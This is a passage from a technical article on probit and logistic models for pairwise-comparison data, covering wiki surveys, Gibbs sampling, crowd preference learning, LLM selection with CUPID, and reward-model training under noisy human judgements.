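Visitors wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas in New York's survey and seven of the top ten in the OECD's. Their ideas scored lower on average than the organisers', but there were more of them and their scores varied more, so visitors' ideas received most of the extreme scores.

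Other organisations have used the same software, All Our Ideas. *Global Consensus From Clinicians Regarding Low Back Pain Outcome Indicators* describes a survey that opened in 2016 with seven answers and asked which outcomes show real improvement in older patients. In 2024, more than 2,200 New Jersey workers ranked their concerns about generative AI, according to the Citizens Foundation (2024), which now maintains the software. When Salganik and Levy published *Wiki Surveys* in a journal (2015), the All Our Ideas site had collected about 7 million responses. The Citizens Foundation's *Wiki surveys* page now lists over 69 million votes in 30,957 surveys.

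New York's 269 ideas form 36,046 pairs, which is more than the number of votes. The average voter in the model cast 19 votes and so saw at most 38 ideas. New ideas start with no votes, so the software favors pairs with few votes. It shows a pair with probability roughly proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes the pair already has. A new pair is therefore about three times as likely to appear as one with two votes.

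### A utility for every voter and idea

Salganik and Levy give voter j her own utility for idea k, written u_jk. The probability that she picks A over B is Φ(u_jA − u_jB), with the noise σ set to 1. Two further assumptions connect the voters:

u_jk is normal with mean μ_k and standard deviation 1,

μ_k is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

The group mean μ_k is the average appeal of idea k. The prior on each voter's utilities is hierarchical, this time with an unknown mean instead of an unknown width. The posterior is

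p(u, μ | D) ∝ Π Φ(u_winner − u_loser) × Π N(u_jk; μ_k, 1) × Π N(μ_k; 0, 4),

where the first product runs over the votes, the second over all voters and ideas, and the third over the ideas. N(x; m, v) is the normal density at x with mean m and variance v.

Suppose many earlier votes have shown that μ_A is 1 higher than μ_B. For a voter who has not yet answered, the difference u_jA − u_jB has mean 1 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. Her noise adds another 1 to the variance, so she picks A with probability Φ(1/√3) = 0.72. If she picks B, the probability that she would pick A at a second showing drops to 0.40. Her own answer changes the prediction a lot because utilities vary between voters in the model.

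That answer gives almost no information about her opinion of an idea she has not seen, so the model draws her utility for that idea from the group's distribution. The model drew about 90 per cent of the utilities in the two surveys this way.

A new idea borrows from the prior on μ_k. Suppose it has faced only ideas whose group mean is known to be zero, and a different voter judged it each time. It then wins with probability Φ(μ_k/√3), and the formulas for one pair give these results:

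| Record | Mean of μ_k | Standard deviation | Chance that μ_k is below zero | Chance of winning the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No votes | 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| One win | 1.21 | 1.60 | 23% | 0.69 |
| Two wins | 1.74 | 1.44 | 11% | 0.78 |

After two wins, the idea still has a one in nine chance of being worse than its opponents. The average New York idea appeared in almost 200 votes, so the group means there depended much less on the prior.

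Salganik and Levy summarise the posterior by giving each idea a score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance that a randomly chosen voter would prefer it to a randomly chosen idea. The website needs scores immediately, so it uses a simpler formula, 100 × (wins + 1)/(wins + losses + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession again, and with no losses it gives 67 after one win and 75 after two. The two scores correlated at about 0.95 in both surveys. The simpler score ignores the strength of an idea's opponents and counts every vote equally, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once.

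The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) used the simpler score to rank 136 statements about making AI safe for the public, based on votes from 1,000 Americans. Participants wrote 44 of the statements, including the top five, which scored between 63 and 67. With 1,000 votes on a statement, a score near 65 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the exact order of the top five may be partly due to chance.

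### Pinning the origin

Salganik and Levy fix the origin of utility by picking an arbitrary idea and giving its group mean a prior variance of 0.000001, which holds that mean at zero to within a few thousandths. The other group means have a prior variance of 4. Individual voters can still differ in how much they like the reference idea.

Under the prior, preferences tend to be milder in comparisons that involve the reference idea, as with the reference shot in mini-golf. The prior also pulls all the other ideas towards the reference, which would matter if the reference were unusually popular and votes were scarce.

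### Where borrowing goes wrong

Salganik and Levy got essentially the same results when they changed the standard deviation between voters from 1 to 0.5 and to 2. They were more worried about the assumption that the votes an idea has received are a fair guide to everyone else's opinion of it.

In Salganik and Levy's example, vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often. Most of the votes on "more bike racks" then come from vegans, and the model fills in other voters' missing opinions from a group mean that is too high. The same problem arises if opinions change during the survey, since only later visitors can judge an idea submitted late. Salganik and Levy suggest adding voters' characteristics to the model.

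### Gibbs sampling, one round at a time

The New York model has about 375,000 individual utilities, and Durante's exact sampler is impractical with 26,604 votes. Salganik and Levy used a method that James Albert and Siddhartha Chib published in 1993. It uses data augmentation, which means treating the impression differences (utility difference plus noise) as extra unknowns. Gibbs sampling then draws each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of the others.

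Take two ideas, with B as the reference, so that μ_B is zero. Voters 1 and 2 picked A, voter 3 picked B, and voter 4 never saw the pair. Let d_j be voter j's utility for A minus her utility for B. It has mean μ_A and variance 2. Start with μ_A and every d_j at zero. (The draws below are invented.)

1. Draw an impression difference z_j for each answer, from a normal distribution with mean d_j and standard deviation 1. Keep only the positive side if the voter picked A and only the negative side if she picked B. Say the draws are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.7.
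2. Draw d_j for the three voters who answered. With z_j known, this is ordinary linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and d_j is normal with mean (2z_j + μ_A)/3 and variance 2/3. The means are 0.60, 0.27 and −0.47. Say the draws are 1.1, −0.2 and −0.6.
3. Draw d_4 from the group's distribution, which has mean μ_A and variance 2. Say the draw is 0.9.
4. Draw μ_A given all four differences, which sum to 1.2. Its precision is 4/2 + 1/4 = 2.25, so it is normal with mean (1.2/2)/2.25 = 0.27 and variance 1/2.25 = 0.44. Say the draw is 0.5.

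The next round starts from these values. Voter 2's utility difference is now −0.2. Because she picked A, her next impression difference must be positive, so it comes from the positive side of a normal distribution centred on −0.2. After many rounds, the draws follow the posterior distribution.

Gaussian noise makes every step easy. Given the utilities, the impression differences are independent, so the program can draw them one by one. The utilities have a Gaussian distribution once the impression differences are fixed. With the logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry model, step 2 would not produce a Gaussian, which is why Salganik and Levy chose Thurstone-Mosteller.

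They ran three chains of 200,000 rounds, discarded the first half of each and kept every 200th draw from the rest, which left 1,500 draws. This took about 36 hours for each survey on a fast desktop computer.

### When the sampler moves slowly

Successive draws resemble each other, because the new parameters depend on impression differences that came from the old ones. For one pair and one voter, the correlation between successive draws of the utility difference is

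1 − (variance of the draw in step 2) / (posterior variance).

With ten answers and a prior standard deviation of 3, the variance in step 2 is 1/(10 + 1/9) = 0.099. If eight of the ten answers favour A, the posterior variance is 0.21 and the correlation is 0.52. If all ten favour A, the posterior variance is 2.62 and the correlation is 0.96. It then takes at least 50 rounds to get as much information as from one independent draw.

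More data can make the data-augmentation sampler even less efficient. Johndrow, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Inefficiency of Data Augmentation for Large Sample Imbalanced Data*, studied data with a single "yes" among n answers. Each round of sampling gave the equivalent of 0.18 independent draws at n = 10, 0.026 at n = 100 and 0.002 at n = 10,000. The sampler's steps shrink in proportion to 1/√n, while the posterior narrows much more slowly. They also tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the logistic version, and it gave about 0.2 for every n.

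A weak prior can also slow the computation. *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression* (Ascolani and Zanella, 2025) proves an upper limit on the number of rounds needed to get close to the posterior. For n showings of one pair, the limit is proportional to 2 + ns², apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting point. With ten answers, 2 + ns² is 2.9 at s = 0.3, 12 at s = 1 and 92 at s = 3.

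The limit covers the worst possible set of answers, and typical data can be much easier. One of their simulations had 600 answers and a parameter that affects every answer equally, which in a survey could be a habit of picking the idea on the left. The estimated upper bound was 591 rounds when all the answers were the same and 17 when the model had generated them. An extra step that updates this parameter without using the impression differences solved the problem in their simulations.

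Step 3 of the wiki survey's sampler causes another delay. About 90 per cent of the utilities that enter step 4 are fresh draws around the old group mean, so they pull the new mean back towards the old one. The program could leave these utilities out of step 4 and draw them only when it saves its results. This would make the group means move faster without changing the posterior.

### Learning which voters are alike

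In the wiki survey model, a voter who loves bike racks is no more likely than anyone else to love bike lanes. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, add that kind of connection. In their model, which also uses the probit likelihood, person j's utility for item a is

u_j(a) = t(a) + v₁(a)w₁(j) + … + v_C(a)w_C(j).

The function t is the consensus utility that everyone shares. Each of the C other terms is a taste that people hold to different degrees. For example, v₁ might be 2 for bike racks and 1.5 for bike lanes. A keen cyclist might have w₁ = 1, and someone who resents bicycles might have w₁ = −1. A vote for bike racks then suggests that w₁ is positive, which raises the voter's estimated utility for bike lanes.

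All these functions have zero-mean Gaussian process priors. The widths of those priors have their own priors, so the model can shrink unnecessary tastes towards zero. To handle thousands of people and items, Simpson and Gurevych fit a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Each step uses a small random batch of answers, so memory use does not grow with the data.

They first tested the model on people's rankings of sushi, which they turned into pairwise judgements. The table gives the share of held-out judgements that each method predicted correctly.

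| Method | 100 people, 5 answers each | 100 people, 20 answers each | 5,000 people, 10 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility for everyone | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A separate model for each person | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Crowd model | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Borrowing from other people's answers helped most when each person had given only five answers. With 20 answers about ten kinds of sushi, a person's own data were nearly enough. In the largest test, the separate models ranked the items better than the crowd model, with a rank correlation of 0.60 against 0.54.

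The second test used data from 1,442 crowd workers, who judged which of two online arguments was more convincing. The data covered 1,052 arguments and about 16,400 training pairs, or 11 per worker. Each method was tested on debates left out of its training data. One baseline, CrowdBT, treats disagreement between workers as error and estimates how accurate each worker is. Simpson and Gurevych combined CrowdBT with a Gaussian process so that it could handle new arguments.

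| Method | Consensus | Individual workers | Workers with over 50 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdBT with a Gaussian process | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| One utility for everyone | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Crowd model without the consensus t | – | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Crowd model | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The crowd model's rankings were significantly better than those of both baselines, but its accuracy was only one or two percentage points higher than that of a single shared utility. Its probabilities were slightly worse than the single utility's, both for the consensus and for individual workers overall. The consensus term raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72 across all workers but made no difference for those with more than 50 training pairs, which is consistent with it mainly helping to predict workers who gave few answers.

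## Language models judged by people: few comparisons and uneven noise

Simpson and Gurevych could predict one worker's choices partly from the answers of more than a thousand others. Other people's answers help less when a person's needs are unusual. A small clinic choosing a language model may want medical knowledge, help with billing and a low price, and its staff may have time for only a handful of comparisons. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* describes CUPID, a program for such users. In each round the user writes a prompt, reads two models' answers and picks one. After a few rounds the program recommends a model.

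### Matching a user to a model

CUPID gives each language model a latent utility for the user. It uses a probit likelihood and a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, as in the exoskeleton studies, but its kernel compares the models' capabilities.

To choose the next pair, the program scores each model by its posterior mean plus a multiple of its posterior standard deviation, and shows the user the two models with the highest scores. If the multiple is 1, a model with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.6 scores 0.8, ahead of one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, which scores 0.7. The user therefore sees some models mainly because their estimates are still uncertain.

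Users often can't say what they want, so the program keeps separate utilities for several possible objectives and a probability for each. Suppose there are two objectives, low price and thoroughness, which start out equally likely. The user picks a model that had a 0.8 chance of winning if the objective was low price and a 0.3 chance if it was thoroughness. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of low price from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73.

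Two more terms adjust the scores. One favours models that fit a remark the user typed, such as "I need a cheap model", and the other penalises expensive models when spending is ahead of budget. These terms determine the first pair, because all the models have the same mean and variance under the prior.

The paper gives two main reasons for preferring probit to the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. One is that probit fits naturally with a Gaussian prior, because the chance of the next answer then has the simple formula used for the step lengths, Φ(m/√(σ² + v)). The logistic curve has no such formula. With an estimated difference of m = 1, a posterior variance of v = 3 and σ = 1, the chance is 0.69, whereas ignoring the posterior variance would give 0.84. The result is still approximate, because CUPID's Gaussian posterior is itself a Laplace approximation.

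The other reason is that Bradley-Terry models mainly yield point estimates, which is common practice but not a requirement of the curve. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a Bradley-Terry model that takes N example preferences and returns a distribution over the choice probability for a new pair. With its uniform prior and the penalty weight set to 1, the best mean for a training pair is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession after N unanimous answers.

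CUPID's main tests used 25 OpenAI models and simulated users, each played by another language model working from a hidden list of objectives. The table compares CUPID with two other methods, LMA and ε-greedy. LMA uses a Bradley-Terry model and is a variant of the system behind LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The ε-greedy method mostly shows the models that have done best so far and occasionally shows a random one. Each row covers five runs.

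| Objectives | Suitable models out of 25 | CUPID: runs that succeeded (average rounds) | LMA | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100% (2.2) | 60% | 80% |
| 7 | 10 | 100% (1.0) | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 100% (2.0) | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% (2.4) | 80% | 80% |

CUPID succeeded in all 20 runs, LMA in 13 and the ε-greedy method in 17. The difference from LMA is too large to be luck, but the difference from the ε-greedy method might be luck. The yes-or-no answers alone can't explain CUPID's speed. Two answers carry at most two bits of information, and finding one of two suitable models among 25 takes about 3.6 bits. The typed remarks, the prices and the descriptions of the models must have supplied the rest. The tests included no logistic version of CUPID, so they don't show whether the probit curve contributed anything.

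In a blinded study, 51 people used CUPID and LMA side by side and then rated the model each system chose. They found CUPID's choices clearly cheaper and of comparable or better quality. LMA ignores price, so the quality ratings are the fairer test. CUPID's advantage grew as people's aims became vaguer, but according to the paper, it can be redundant for someone with a short list of explicit requirements.

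### Ratings and comparisons together

Comparisons are a slow way to search a large pool, because many pairs contain two items that are nowhere near the top. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* therefore also lets evaluators give single items a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The aim is to find the best few language models, job applicants or product ideas on a small budget. The model treats a rating as a comparison with a fixed threshold t:

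P(thumbs-up for item i) = Φ((u(i) − t)/σ_r),

where σ_r is the noise in ratings. Comparisons have their own noise, σ.

Every item's utility has the same independent Gaussian prior with mean zero. This prior is "exchangeable", meaning that swapping two items' labels leaves it unchanged. The paper recommends an exchangeable prior when nothing distinguishes the items beforehand, or when the items are people and favouring some of them in the prior would raise ethical or legal concerns.

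To fix the arbitrary scale of utility, the paper sets the prior variance to 10 instead of setting σ to 1. It then derives the noise from the evaluators' accuracy. The utility difference between two random items has a standard deviation of √20, so the prior-to-noise ratio is s = √20/σ. The true difference and the evaluator's noisy impression of it have correlation s/√(1 + s²), which gives

P(evaluator ranks two random items correctly) = 1/2 + arctan(s)/π.

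An accuracy of 85 per cent means s = 1.96 and σ = 2.28. Ratios s of 0.3, 1 and 3 correspond to accuracies of 59, 75 and 90 per cent. The accuracy therefore sets the strength of the prior. It is much easier to think about than a variance, and an analyst can check it by asking evaluators to compare some pairs whose correct order she knows.

The program sets a cut-off so that the number of items expected to exceed it equals the number to be selected. It then computes the expected shortfall below the cut-off for each item it currently selects, and the expected excess above it for each item it rejects. It chooses the rating or comparison that should most reduce the sum of these amounts per unit of cost. Ratings also reveal the average utility of the whole pool, but this doesn't affect the choice, because raising every item equally doesn't change which ones are best.

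Near the end of the budget, the program switches to the knowledge gradient, which looks only one step ahead. Using this rule throughout would often leave the program unable to choose between questions, because they all have zero value when no single answer can change the current selection.

The experiments simulated 10 to 160 items, with a budget equal to four ratings per item. Ratings were 75 per cent accurate and comparisons 85 per cent. Results were measured by the shortfall, which is the utility lost by not selecting the truly best items. Using only ratings gave a shortfall 1.34 to 15.9 times that of the full method. When a comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings, using only comparisons did about as well as mixing the two. When it used as much as three, the shortfall rose by 57 to 167 per cent for comparisons alone and by 43 to 88 per cent for the mixture. The program typically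 began with ratings and later used comparisons near the cut-off.

The program approximates the posterior by a Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian with 2,000 draws from the exact posterior changed the shortfall by 4 per cent on average and 13 per cent at most. The approximation errors therefore had little effect here, although they were large for ten unanimous answers about one pair.

### Probit against logistic

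A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry form as the canonical way to build one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) compares seven methods of training language models on preferences and lists four as Bradley-Terry.

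Multiplying the utility difference by about 1.7 before applying the logistic curve matches its scale to that of Φ. The important differences are then in the tails:

| Utility difference | Contrary answers per million, probit | The same, logistic | Log-likelihood cost of one contrary answer, probit | The same, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 158,700 | 154,500 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2σ | 22,800 | 32,300 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
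| 3σ | 1,350 | 6,060 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 4σ | 32 | 1,110 | 10.4 | 6.8 |

The slope of the loss determines how strongly an answer affects the estimate. For an answer that contradicts a difference of 4σ, the slope is 4.2 under probit and 1.7 under logistic. The probit slope keeps growing with the difference, while the logistic slope never exceeds 1.7.

Suppose the engineer scores walking clips by speed alone. A viewer judges 100 pairs that differ by one unit of speed and picks the faster clip 84 times. Fitted by maximum likelihood, the probit and logistic curves both predict a 0.84 probability of picking the faster clip in such pairs. The viewer then judges a pair that differs by five units and clicks on the slower clip by mistake. After refitting, the prediction for one-unit pairs is 0.74 under probit and 0.79 under logistic. The single mistake lowered both predictions noticeably, but it moved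 the probit prediction twice as far.

This is a good argument for the logistic curve when people are sometimes inattentive. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains that its software uses the Bradley-Terry model, which uses this curve, because it is simpler to compute, has many extensions, and gives nearly the same estimates as Thurstone's Case V. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* collects further justifications, including Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer.

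Probit's advantages come from the Gaussian distribution. If a judgement contains several independent Gaussian errors, such as those from mood, a poor screen and haste, their sum is also Gaussian, whereas a sum of independent logistic errors isn't logistic. The exact skew-normal posterior and the simple Gibbs steps also depend on Gaussian noise. These properties are useful for computing a posterior over a few dozen answers, but matter much less to someone who wants only the best-fitting weights of a large network.

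Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It normally uses the logistic curve, but *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* derives a version with Φ. Both versions apply their curve to βΔ, where Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The paper shows that β is the penalty for drifting from the original model divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. Doubling both leaves β unchanged, so the noise scale can't be inferred from a value of β that works well.

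Human data that separate the probit and logistic models are hard to find. A test would need three options, A, B and C, with A beating B and B beating C 93.3 per cent of the time each. The probit model then puts A 1.5σ above B and B 1.5σ above C, so A should lose to C about 1.3 times in 1,000. In the logistic model the odds multiply, so A should lose to C about 5 times in 1,000. Detecting the difference would take a few thousand answers to the very easy question of A against C. Even then, if people pressed a random button 1 per cent of the time, they would add about 5 contrary answers per 1,000, and judges who otherwise followed the probit model would look logistic.

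*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) proves that two models of this family can differ significantly in how accurately they recover utilities. But its results cover choices from sets of any size, and it doesn't establish which curve describes people better.

### A separate spread for each response

Both curves assume the same noise for every option, but some responses divide opinion more than others. People may agree that a plain answer is acceptable but disagree sharply about a joke. With one fixed noise level, a reward model can represent a split vote only by giving the two responses similar scores.

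*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) returns to Thurstone's unequal dispersions. Its network predicts a mean utility and a spread for each response, and combines the spreads of two responses as in Case III.

Comparisons can't fully determine these numbers. Their origin and scale are arbitrary, but this is harmless because an analyst can fix both by convention.

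Thurstone could separate means from spreads because each of his items was compared with many others. A language-model dataset often has just two responses to a prompt, so each pair supplies one proportion for estimating two means and two spreads. If 69 per cent of people prefer the first response, its mean could be 0.5 higher with both spreads at 0.71, or 3 higher with both spreads at 4.24. Using the network to separate the two cases requires assuming that similar responses to other prompts have similar means and spreads. In the experiments, the means and spreads the network learned from comparisons alone were strongly correlated.

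Fang and colleagues add two "anchors", which are labels that record whether a response clears a low bar t₁ and a high bar t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal deviates of the probabilities of clearing them. Then

spread = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and mean = t₁ + spread × z₁.

With bars at −1 and 1, a response that clears the low bar 97.7 per cent of the time and the high bar half the time has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If it clears the low bar only 84.1 per cent of the time and the high bar still half the time, its mean is still 1 but its spread is 2. Two bars are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the spread.

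In their experiments, Fang and colleagues generated the labels by scoring each response with an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model and placing the bars at a low and a high quantile of the scores. A response with a fixed score always clears or always misses a given bar, so these labels contain no direct information about how much people disagree. Part of the spread that the network learns may just reflect its difficulty in predicting the score.

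The next table gives accuracy for a network based on Llama-3.2-3B, with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RewardBench and PPE-P are two collections of test comparisons.

| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
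| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, the extra spreads did not reliably improve on Bradley-Terry. The anchors helped a lot on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P. They also gave the network new information about quality from a capable judge, which the other methods didn't receive. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same scores would have shown how much of the gain came from modelling the spread.

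Quality labels sometimes bring smaller gains. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) used labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to train a different kind of reward distribution, in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The labels raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three benchmarks.

A spread is useful when a program chooses among many candidate responses. Fang and colleagues ranked responses by a quantile of their utility instead of the mean. At the 25th percentile, a response with mean 1 and spread 2 scores −0.35 and one with mean 0.8 and spread 0.5 scores 0.46, so the response with the smaller spread ranks higher. Ranking by lower quantiles selected responses that scored higher on another reward model, UltraRM-13b.

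### Errors that depend on what the viewer sees

Noise can also vary with the pair. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons from a program that always picked the better clip, after reversing 10 to 40 per cent of its answers. In one condition the reversals were random. In others they were more likely for pairs of similar clips, pairs with very different joint forces, or pairs that the learner's own reward model scored almost equally.

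The learner used RIME, a method that looks for answers its reward model considers very unlikely and discards or reverses them. These are the average final scores over five runs for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot:

| Answers reversed | At random | Similar clips | Clips the reward model finds closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 |
| 20% | 555 | 568 | 455 |
| 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
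| 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |

The differences at 10 per cent are within the variation between runs, but the drop from 473 to 182 at 30 per cent is larger than that variation. But on another robot, Walker, errors on the closest pairs did less harm than random errors at 30 per cent, with scores of 498 and 363 respectively. RIME also often scored lower than methods with no filter. A filter that accepts answers close to the model's own predictions has trouble catching errors on pairs where those predictions are uncertain.

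The Thurstone-Mosteller model predicts errors on close pairs, but at a rate of at most one half. In the last column of the table, the closest pairs received the wrong answer every time, which no value of σ can reproduce. A model fitted to these answers without correction will learn the reverse of the true preference on those pairs.

Li and colleagues got more encouraging results with real judging errors. They asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to judge images of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was wrong 45.8 per cent of the time, yet the learner reached a score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to the damage errors will do.

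### How a posterior becomes sure of the wrong answer

More answers narrow the posterior whether or not the noise model is right. With enough of them, the posterior settles on the parameters that best reproduce the observed answers, even if those answers reflect something other than preference.

Suppose clip A is better, but its main strength is easy to miss, and 60 per cent of answers favour B. With a prior-to-noise ratio of 1, the model's probability that A is better changes as follows.

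| Answers | Answers for A | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 27% |
| 100 | 40 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 400 | less than one in a billion |

The model's arithmetic is correct, but its only explanation for a majority of answers for B is that B has the higher utility.

Dependent answers also cause overconfidence, as in the room-temperature simulation. Suppose a viewer forms one impression of A and B and repeats it ten times. With a ratio of 1, the probability that her answer is the reverse of her true preference is 1/4. Wrongly treating the ten answers as independent gives 1/2,048.

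Assuming the wrong amount of noise can matter even if the shape of its distribution is right. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* tests a program that assumes accuracies of 75 per cent for ratings and 85 per cent for comparisons, when the true figures are 85 and 90. Its shortfall was 41 per cent higher with 80 items, and 74 per cent higher with 160, than that of a program with the right figures. An item one prior standard deviation above average received a thumbs-up 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent under the program's assumed noise. Under that assumption, a 97.5 per cent approval rate implied an item about twice as far above average. The program became confident in its top items too early and began comparing them before it had rated enough of the others.

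The opposite mistake, overestimating the evaluators' accuracy, made the program perform 3 to 9 per cent better than it did with the right figures. The selection rule evidently isn't optimal even when its assumptions are true.

### Which remedy fits which error

A lapse rate handles careless clicks. It assumes that the viewer presses a random button with a small probability ε, so that

P(viewer picks A) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)Φ((u(A) − u(B))/σ).

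With ε = 0.02, every answer has a probability of at least 0.01, so no single answer can lower the log-likelihood by more than 4.6. In the speed example, the mistaken click on the five-unit pair then leaves the prediction for one-unit pairs at 0.84. However, this floor, like the one in the policy model, can give the posterior several peaks even when utility is linear.

A lapse rate might also help programs that choose which pairs to compare. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* simulated listening tests in which 10 to 40 per cent of judgements were reversed at random. A Bayesian method that picked the most informative pairs generally gave the most accurate scores. With 32 sounds, noisy judgements and 30 per cent reversals, simpler methods that paired sounds with similar scores could do better. The paper suggests that the noise had distorted the Bayesian method's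 estimates of which pairs would be informative.

If some annotators are careful and others aren't, each needs their own σ. On a nearly even pair, the information in an answer is proportional to 1/σ², so one answer from a judge with σ = 0.5 carries as much information as 100 from a judge with σ = 5. A model with a single σ gives every answer the same weight. In the simulations for *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, ignoring a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy between two types of evaluator raised the shortfall by about 15 per cent with 80 or 160 items, and by little or nothing with 20. To estimate each person's σ, an analyst needs several answers from that person on pairs that other people have also judged.

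Separate noise levels don't help when people want different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on who answered, which pairs they saw and how the model combines their votes. The crowd model and the wiki survey's separate utilities for each voter address this problem. Separate utilities also limit the damage when one person repeats a mistaken impression, because her answers mainly change the estimates of her own utilities.

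Fitting these models requires knowing which answers came from the same person. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise answers alone can't identify the different types of annotator in a group, while rankings of three or more responses can. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. But B comes second in every complete ranking, whereas random rankings would put it second a third of the time.

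Anchors help when the problem is the scale, or when some responses are more divisive than others. They help less against a bias that everyone shares, because people who overlook a flaw when comparing two clips will probably overlook it when rating one. An engineer who suspects that viewers are swayed by smooth movement can add smoothness to the model as a separate term and leave it out when she computes utility. She can't determine from the answers whether she should, because viewers fooled by smoothness would make the same choices as viewers who value it.
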